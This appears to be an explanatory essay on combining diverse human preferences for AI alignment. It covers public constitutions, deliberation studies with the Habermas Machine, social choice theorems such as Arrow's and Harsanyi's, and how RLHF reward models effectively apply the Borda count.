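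The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement s a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. With two groups, a statement scores 0.19 if 95% of one and 20% of the other agree, but 0.72 if 85% of both agree. A statement that a small group rejects therefore scores low even if a large group supports it.

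Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic was already using. This put the cutoff at 0.723. The method sensibly made the two constitutions comparable, but it meant that the number of ideas in Anthropic's document determined how much agreement a statement needed to be included.

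The dementia example shows what this kind of selection does. Suppose the 55 people who rank the answers A (truth), B (talking around it), C (lie) form one group, and the 45 who rank them B, C, A form the other. Everyone votes on four statements.

| Statement | Agree among the 55 | Agree among the 45 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be kind to the mother | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Be honest | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |
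| Talk around the death rather than lie about it | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Tell her the truth rather than talk around it | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |

With a cutoff of 0.723, the first three statements become the constitution. They reflect a real consensus, which is useful because it rules out C. But the constitution doesn't settle the choice between A and B, on which people split 55 to 45, and someone who read only the constitution wouldn't know about that split.

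Selection doesn't explain all the agreement that Huang and colleagues found. They also measured how divided the votes were on each statement, as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25. If nobody passed, that would mean a split of 87.5% to 12.5%, and two random participants would vote the same way 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that people largely agree about how chatbots should behave. However, the median counts every statement equally, and participants decided what to propose. If more of them ask for a respectful chatbot than for a position on free speech, the typical statement will be one that few people oppose.

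OpenAI's consultation produced a second dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After ranking the four answers, participants rated six criteria from −10 (a good answer should avoid this) to 10 (a good answer should do this), and could write and rate their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers published all of these, along with a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four criteria per request. They used language models and human review to choose criteria that had high average ratings and didn't conflict with or repeat each other. Readers can compare the two versions to see what this selection removed.

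In one request, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection to discrimination and also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A reply could hardly do both, and CoVal-core contains neither criterion. Its four criteria for this request include warning the manager about the legal risks and challenging the stereotype. The list looks coherent partly because it leaves out the conflicting criteria about whether to criticize the manager.

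A criterion that 60% of people rate 8 and 40% rate −7 averages 2, so it counts as something people want. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. They published the full set so others could study the conflicts.

### From a principle to an answer

If people who accept the same criteria also agreed about how to apply them, the criteria should predict which answers they like. Hitzig and colleagues tested this by scoring the original answers on the criteria they met. They compared the resulting order with the combined ranking of the participants, who had also rated the criteria. The two matched on 61% of pairs with the full set of criteria and on 58% with CoVal-core. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall must come from the scoring, since four yes-or-no criteria can't capture how well an answer is written. Still, what people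 say they want from an answer doesn't reliably predict which one they will choose.

The criteria did better in a follow-up with 982 people, matching the combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. This test was easier in one respect because the researchers had rewritten one of the three answers to meet more of the criteria. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria, like the AI judges described earlier, predicted the group's average opinion better than one person's.

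People can also disagree about whether two principles are compatible. In another request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". CoVal-core includes one criterion that the reply should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, and another that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some people would see the second criterion as part of treating everyone neutrally, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably see it as taking a side.

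Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. In a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, equivalent to a win rate of about 53%.

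The researchers also compared both models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans. The public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. If so, following rules that the public supports made the model worse at distribution matching. This can happen because people who enjoy political arguments may still want a chatbot to stay out of them.

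Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. They included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. They suggest that future consultations show participants examples of a model's behaviour, let them discuss the principles, and have them judge particular cases.

Public consultation can settle tradeoffs, but it may take a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient stood to gain, and people objected that it could be unfair to the elderly and neglect urgent cases. In a process that took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, officials replaced it with a formula that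 weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that the statements in *Collective Constitutional AI* are too vague to show that people share a value. One principle in the public's constitution was that the model should choose the response with the most good qualities. People who vote for such a statement may have quite different qualities in mind.

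Their alternative is to ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The language model GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what a good reply should take into account, and summarized each person's answer on a "values card". If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what had mattered to them then.

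Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. A developer could use it to find the value that people consider wisest in a given situation. This is a modest, practical version of asking what people would want on reflection.

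Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Although the subjects were divisive, 89% thought their value's position was fair. This is encouraging evidence about the procedure, but participants had not seen how a chatbot trained on the graph would reply. They might have been less satisfied if they had seen it tell the girl something they thought was wrong.

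The stories are a bigger problem because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Showing some participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction would help measure this influence. If many people also called that change wiser, the links would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' values.

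The graph is also selective, because the researchers left out any conflict between two values that they couldn't resolve, which happened about 4% of the time. They argue that most conflicts are illusory, because the values apply in different situations or because a slogan hides a value that others could accept. That may be true of many. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a right could both want the chatbot to help the girl find an older person she trusts. But they still disagree about abortion, and they will want different answers if she asks the chatbot whether it is wrong.

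### Whether discussion brings people together

Consultations mostly collect opinions that people already hold. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, whose opinions could change during the study. The experiments tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system built by Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

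Participants usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and the system drafted many statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predictions like votes in an election to choose which drafts to show the group. Members ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then revised the statement, and the members voted again.

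In a separate test, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so this doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the simulated election, which picks the most acceptable wording from many, contributed most to the high ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* chose its statements in much the same way.

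But people also moved closer together on the questions themselves. Before and after the sessions, they rated how much they agreed with a position on each question. Tessler and colleagues measured how united a group was by the gap between the shares that agreed and disagreed, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. On average, the gap grew by about 8 points. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person in 25 switching. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

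Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without getting a group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. This makes it unlikely that people converged only because they had seen what others thought. However, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

Small groups can also agree internally and still disagree with each other. Two groups of five might discuss lowering the voting age, one starting three to two in favor and the other three to two against. If each minority comes to agree with its majority, the ten people are still split five to five, and the two sides may now be more certain. Psychologists call it group polarization when a group that leans one way moves further in that direction after discussion. One explanation is that its members hear more arguments from the larger side. Tessler and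 colleagues found some movement of this kind. Where a group disagreed at first, its majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and its minority in 20% to 26%. They also note that in earlier research, citizens' assemblies sometimes made opinions more alike and sometimes polarized them.

To learn whether a whole population's opinions converge, researchers need to compare many groups on the same questions. Deliberative polls do this by surveying a representative sample before and after participants receive balanced information and discuss it. Tessler and colleagues ran a similar exercise, a virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to represent the United Kingdom. The assembly used the Habermas Machine in three weekly one-hour sessions, without the usual briefings or expert testimony. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions.

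The table shows the share of participants who agreed with each position. The last two columns are calculated with the agreement formula used earlier for raters, treating everyone who did not agree, including neutral participants, as disagreeing.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Two people on the same side before | Two people on the same side after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 52.0% | 62.5% |
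| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 64.6% | 74.5% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 68.0% |

Disagreement shrank on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero. On asylum, people moved 12 points in the same direction and ended up almost evenly split. On national pride, a minority view became a majority view of nearly the same size. Views on Brexit did not change. Discussion can therefore change what a population thinks without reducing how much it disagrees.

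These shifts came from exploratory analyses, and the evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net zero than for the other two. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups had moved because the system's statements favored one side, and found no sign of it. People gave their second ratings right after the discussion, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted.

### What endorsing a group statement means

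People can endorse a statement without sharing a preference. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that "common ground" includes claims that people accept for a conversation without necessarily believing them. A group might also unanimously endorse a statement that it agrees on one point and disagrees on another. In the dementia example, all 100 people could sign a statement that the mother deserves kindness, that nobody should lie to her if they can avoid it, and that families differ over whether to keep telling her the truth. The statement would describe their views accurately, but it would not settle how the chatbot should reply.

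Critics think discussion has important purposes besides reaching agreement. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that the Habermas Machine treats people as isolated processors of information, and that the study failed to measure trust, mutual respect or empathy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be structured to produce consensus.

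The system's developers accept that people who never meet have less chance to build trust, which could make an agreement harder to put into practice. But they argue that privacy also frees participants from social pressure, and that it is an open question whether a good proposal requires personal contact. They intend the statements as drafts for people to criticize and vote on, not as binding decisions. They also expect a problem with larger groups, where a system that seeks the widest endorsement might produce short, bland statements. One remedy they propose is to find common ground within small groups first and then between groups, so that participants can inspect the statements at each stage.

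## What social choice theorems prove about combining preferences

A group that still disagrees after discussion needs an aggregation rule, which combines its members' preferences into one decision. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. Its best-known theorems show that no rule can have all the properties in certain desirable combinations. These theorems are sound, but they don't imply that aligning an AI system with a whole population is impossible, as some writers have concluded.

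### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that majorities can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three siblings, Ruth, Sam and Tess, have to agree on what to tell their mother in the dementia example. Their options are A (telling the truth), B (talking around the death) and C (lying).

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
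|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Tess | C | A | B |

Tess puts B last because she thinks evasions agitate their mother. Ruth and Tess prefer A to B, Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Tess prefer C to A. Every answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the siblings vote between two answers and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

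If every ranking is equally likely, three people ranking three options will produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and a very large group will do so about 8.8% of the time. Cycles become more likely with more options. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer. The preferences of the 100 people in the dementia example don't form a cycle, because a majority prefers A to each of the other answers.

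### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain means that the rule gives a result whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering means that the result is a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
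- Weak Pareto means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship means that there is no one person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except social ordering.

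The conditions clash because independence makes a rule treat each pair of options separately, while social ordering requires the results for all the pairs to fit together. The economist John Geanakoplos, in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, begins by showing that this can prevent a group from compromising. Suppose everyone ranks B either first or last, and the group compromises by putting B in the middle, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Because B is at one end of every ranking, everyone can then move C above A without changing how they rank B against either option. Independence therefore keeps the group's rankings of B against A and C the same. The group must still rank A at least as high as C, although everyone now prefers C to A, which violates weak Pareto. So the group has to put B first or last, even if half its members rank it first and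 half rank it last.

The rest of the proof shows that one person must be a dictator. At first everyone ranks B last, and then one person after another moves B to the top. The group's ranking starts with B last and ends with B first, and it can't put B in the middle, so B must jump from last to first when one particular person switches. Suppose this person ranks the options A, B, C, while everyone who switched earlier has B first and everyone else has B last. On A against B, people's preferences are the same as just before the jump, so the group prefers A. On B against C, they are the same as just after it, so the group prefers B. The group must then prefer A to C, even if everyone else prefers C to A. A similar argument shows that this person also decides every other pair.

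*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the usual lesson that a rule should give up some independence. The Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, does this. Among the 100 people in the dementia example, B scores 72.5%, A 55% and C 22.5%, so B wins. Without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45%. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on whether C, a lie that nobody ranks first, is among the options.

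C provides relevant information, even though its effect on the result looks like a fault. Forty-five people would rather lie to the mother than tell her the truth, which suggests that they object strongly to A, whereas the other 55 all put B second. Unlike majority voting, the Borda count uses this information. The Borda count also matters for AI because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores under ideal conditions.

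### Strategic voting

A rule also needs people to report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable rule can ensure that honesty is always the best policy. If a rule accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner, allows at least three options to win, and has no dictator, then in some situation someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

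The Borda count is easy to manipulate. If 35 of the 55 people who favor A falsely ranked B last instead of second, A and B would tie at 55%, and one more false ranking would make A the winner. These people would be claiming to prefer a lie to B, though they actually rank the lie last. When someone raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda, he is said to have replied that his method was for honest people.

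Raters who score answers can exaggerate too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. Honest scores average 5, but the rater can pull the average down to 4 by giving a 0. The median is 6 either way. If raters only want the final score to be close to the one they think is right, none of them can gain by misreporting when the median is used. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to rules that have to accept any ranking. Here the possible rankings are limited, because someone who thinks 3 is the right score will always prefer 4 to 5.

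The theorem shows that an opportunity to manipulate exists, but not that people will use it. A manipulator needs to know roughly how others will vote, and under some rules the best lie is hard to find even with a computer. A paid rater who can't see anyone else's choices has little of this information, though an organized campaign might have enough.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with individual rights. His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

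| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so society must also rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle.

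Sen showed that no rule can accept all possible preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. One response is to disregard "meddlesome" preferences about other people's private choices, and another is to let rights override unanimous preferences. Critics question whether Sen describes rights correctly, since a right to choose one's own books need not be a right to determine how society ranks outcomes.

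### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used a richer kind of information, people's preferences among gambles, and reached a more positive result. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles fit expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same of the group, using the same probabilities as everyone in it. Finally, he assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. From this he proved that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

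$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x) + c$$

Here U_i(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, w_i is that person's weight, and c is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. If the group must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive. The formula is a sum because the group's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities, and averaging over gambles requires that relationship to be linear.

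In the dementia example, suppose each person's favorite answer has a utility of 1 and their least favorite has 0. If the 55 are indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, B has a utility of 0.5 for them. With equal weights, A totals 55 and B totals 27.5 + 45 = 72.5, so B wins. If each of the 55 counts double, A totals 110 and B totals 100, so A wins. Harsanyi's three assumptions allow both sets of weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change any of their choices, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare one person's units with another's.

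This is also part of why Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's result. Arrow wanted a rule that covers every possible combination of rankings, with independence linking the results across combinations. Harsanyi considered one group with fixed preferences, and his theorem allows the weights to change if those preferences change. Using gambles would not have been enough by itself, because Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if a rule uses the intensity of each person's preferences, as long as it can't compare intensities between people.

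Harsanyi thought he had given an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices among gambles and need not measure well-being. Suppose the 55 are so cautious that they accept B in place of the coin toss, although B gives them only a tenth of the well-being that A would. Total well-being is then 55 for A and 5.5 + 45 = 50.5 for B, so a utilitarian would choose A, but the sum of Harsanyi's utilities is higher for B. The economist John Weymark developed this objection in 1991. He argued that the weighted sum is a convenient way to write down the group's preferences and has no utilitarian meaning of its own. Defenders of Harsanyi, such as the philosopher John Broome, reply that how someone trades an outcome off against others in gambles may be as good a measure as we have of how much it benefits them. Sen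 and Weymark seem right that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism. The argument also needs a premise about what utility measures and another about the weights.

The assumptions are also open to question. The economist Peter Diamond argued that a group may reasonably care about fair procedures. If two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally, then under expected utility theory, tossing a coin is no better than picking one of them, yet it seems fairer. Unanimity is less convincing when people's beliefs differ. *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

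### What it costs to avoid the impossibility results

One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to consider only some combinations of preferences. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied cases where the options fit on a single line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. With an odd number of voters, pairwise majority voting then produces no cycles, and the middle voter's favorite wins. The 100 people in the dementia example fit this description if the line runs from the truth through talking around it to the lie. The siblings don't fit it on any line, because the middle option can't be anyone's last choice out of three, and each answer is some sibling's last choice.

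The rule may fail when people's preferences don't fit along a single dimension, and preferences over answers that differ in honesty, warmth and length may not. Some evidence from deliberative polls suggests that discussion helps people see a question along a shared dimension, so it could prevent cycles even where people still disagree. But avoiding cycles doesn't make the result fair. In the dementia example, majority voting picks A even though 45 people rank it last.

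Comparing how strongly different people feel allows more ways to combine their preferences, but someone has to justify the comparison, and Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. Even with these comparisons, there is more than one reasonable rule. If B gives each of the 55 a well-being of 0.1, choosing the option with the largest total well-being favors A, while choosing the option that is best for whoever is worst off favors B, because A would leave the other 45 with nothing.

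Grades such as "good" and "acceptable" are a less demanding alternative. A rule that ranks options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades, and near the end of his life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left this possibility out. But people need to mean much the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" is another's "good", a similar impossibility result applies.

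A lottery can avoid the need for a single winner. The simplest lottery picks a person at random and follows their first choice, so nobody gains by misreporting. In the dementia example, it gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, which is distribution matching. Two users with the same question may therefore get different answers by chance. The rule also can't select a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If the 45 had ranked the answers C, B, A, it would never select B, although nobody would rank B last. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, every other lottery rule either lets someone gain by misreporting in some situation or sometimes picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

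Peter Fishburn's "maximal lotteries" avoid some of these faults. They draw an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that a random person is at least as likely to prefer the drawn answer to any given rival as to prefer the rival. Each of the siblings' answers gets a one-in-three chance, while A wins every time for the 100 people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects this rule to Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that select several answers for a chatbot to present together. That could work well for advice about the mother, but it wouldn't help a website decide whether to remove a comment.

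### Whether the theorems make alignment impossible

None of these theorems measures how much people disagree. Arrow's theorem would still hold if everyone had identical preferences, because it covers every combination of preferences people could have. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 combinations, and a rule that fails on one of them might still work on all the combinations that actually occur.

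The theorems are also consistent with some rules being better than others. Suppose 34% of voters rank three options X, Y, Z, another 33% rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 33% rank them Z, Y, X. A vote that counts only first choices picks X, which 66% of voters rank last. Pairwise majority voting picks Y, which beats each of the others by about two to one. An and Du (2026) add in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that requiring worst-case guarantees can exclude methods that would do well on realistic data.

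Good rules for combining preferences can still give different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options: 4 voters choose X > Y > Z, 4 choose X > Z > Y, 9 choose Y > Z > X, 4 choose Z > X > Y, and 2 choose Z > Y > X.

| Rule | How it reaches a result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place and one for a second give Z 25, Y 24 and X 20 | Z |
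| Instant runoff | Z has the fewest first places and drops out, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11 | X |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, X over Y | Y |

All three rules treat voters equally, so a developer who chooses between them needs some other reason.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws the much stronger conclusion that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Part of the argument is that, by Arrow's theorem, no unique voting rule lets developers train an AI system while treating all raters equally. But Arrow's theorem allows rules that treat people equally, as all three in the table do. It proves that such rules must fail one of his other conditions. Failing one is a failure of alignment only if alignment requires all five, and Mishra gives no reason to think it requires independence.

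Mishra also uses Sen's theorem to argue that democratic training can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater. In his example, two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra assumes that individual rights require ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and concludes that this conflicts with the Pareto condition. But the only preference the raters share is for 3 over 1, so the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies both the rights and the Pareto condition.

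Sen's theorem shows that letting every user control their own conversations with a chatbot can mean missing an outcome that everyone prefers. In his example, if Lewd and Prude each decide what to read, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint some users, but this follows from their disagreement, without any need for a theorem.

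Mishra's practical advice is more convincing. Companies should disclose how they combine raters' choices, and systems built for particular groups could serve some people better than one system for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several systems, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that AI systems with different goals might conflict.

"Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" treats the theorems as a guide to which properties a developer has to trade off. In one proposal, several people rank the same answers, and an explicit rule combines their rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and the developer combines the predicted ratings for a representative population. Either method would make the choice of rule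 visible and open to criticism. This is a better reading of the theorems than Mishra's, but the proposals were a research agenda, not a tested solution.

They also face problems that elections don't. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas the options in AI training are the possible settings of a model's parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that this makes the classical results hard to apply. Raters see only a tiny sample of the possible answers, and the reward model has to generalize to other answers, requests and people. Halpern and colleagues warn that even if a reward model combines preferences in a way that meets the chosen conditions, the chatbot trained on it may not meet them.

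## What training on human feedback does with disagreement

A developer who trains a reward model on many raters' choices is combining their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. In standard training the rule is close to the Borda count, so a chatbot can learn to favor an answer that most people rank below another. Whether that is a mistake depends on how strong people's preferences are, and raters' choices are only partial evidence of that.

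### From raters' choices to the Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted chance that a rater prefers the first. To find the scores, training computes a penalty, or loss, for each comparison:

$$\text{loss} = \log\big(1 + e^{-(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected}))}\big)$$

Training then adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. The loss for one comparison is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. When raters disagree about a pair, no scores can keep every loss low, so training has to balance some raters' choices against others'.

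Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of what this tradeoff amounts to in an ideal case, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. At the lowest total loss, a tiny change to the score of y makes no difference, so the derivative of the loss with respect to R(y) is zero. This gives

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_z\, P(y \succ z)}_{\text{Borda score of } y} = \operatorname{avg}_z\, \sigma\big(R(y) - R(z)\big)$$

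where the average covers the answers that raters compare with y. The left side is how often people actually prefer y, and the right side is how often the model predicts that they will. The right side rises with R(y), and it is the same function for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher R, so the reward model ranks the answers by Borda score.

In the dementia example, 55 of 100 people rank telling the truth (A) first, talking around it (B) second and lying (C) last. The other 45 rank B first, C second and A last. If raters compare each pair equally often, B's fitted score is 0.53 points above A's, and A's is 0.99 points above C's.

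| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches how often each answer wins on average, but its prediction for every pair is off by 18 points. It predicts that most people prefer B to A, when 55 of the 100 prefer A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors widely acceptable answers, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Here B seems a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

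The next stage of training can exaggerate small gaps in score. Under ideal conditions, the chance of each answer becomes proportional to its original chance times $e^{tR}$, where t is how hard the developer optimizes. If all three answers start out equally likely and t is 1, the chatbot gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. If t is 5, it gives B 93% of the time and A only 7%, even though most people prefer A to B.

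Real reward models can also do worse than the Borda count. Training can't set each answer's score separately, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

### Reducing votes to majority labels

Many developers collect several votes on each comparison and train only on the majority's choice. If the whole population votes, the labels in the dementia example always rank A over B, A over C and B over C, so A gets the highest score. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

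With only a few raters per comparison, using majority labels makes less difference, and B would still have the highest Borda score. A would win only if the majority labels favored it in more than two-thirds of its comparisons, which takes at least 19 raters per comparison when the number of raters is odd. Feedback datasets usually have only a few. The choice of how many people to ask can therefore determine which answer the chatbot learns to give.

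### Distortion, or what choices don't reveal

Suppose we could measure how much each person values each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is comparable between people. The table shows two ways the 100 people might value the answers.

| | A (truth) | B (talking around it) | C (lie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the 55 care mainly about avoiding C** | | | |
| Value to each of the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to each of the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
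| Total | 55 | 94.5 | 36 |
| **If the 55 care mainly about getting A** | | | |
| Value to each of the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value to each of the 45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Total | 95.5 | 50.5 | 42.75 |

The rankings are the same in both cases, but total welfare is much higher with B in one and with A in the other. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the cases alike, so it can't always find the best compromise, if that means the answer with the highest total.

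A rule's distortion is the total welfare of the best option divided by that of the option the rule picks, in the worst case. Here, picking A when B is better gives a ratio of 1.72, and picking B when A is better gives 1.89. A lottery that picks A 53% of the time and B 47% would lower the ratio to about 1.28 in both cases. But worse cases are possible. If the 55 cared only about A and the 45 hardly cared about either option, B would be worth almost nothing to anyone, and the ratio for picking it would have no upper limit.

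*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reaches less pessimistic results by assuming that people choose with some noise. In its model, a person picks answer a over answer b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where u is what an answer is worth to that person and β is how reliably they choose the answer worth more to them. With a β of 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, but over an answer worth 0.9 only about 62% of the time.

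This noise carries information about how strongly people feel. If the 100 people chose this way, A would win 35% of comparisons with B when the 55 care mainly about avoiding C, and 71% when they care mainly about getting A. Standard training would then pick the better answer in both cases. There is some evidence that people do choose this way, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were more consistent when their preferences were strong. But the model also assumes that β is the same for everyone, so it would treat a careless rater as an indifferent one.

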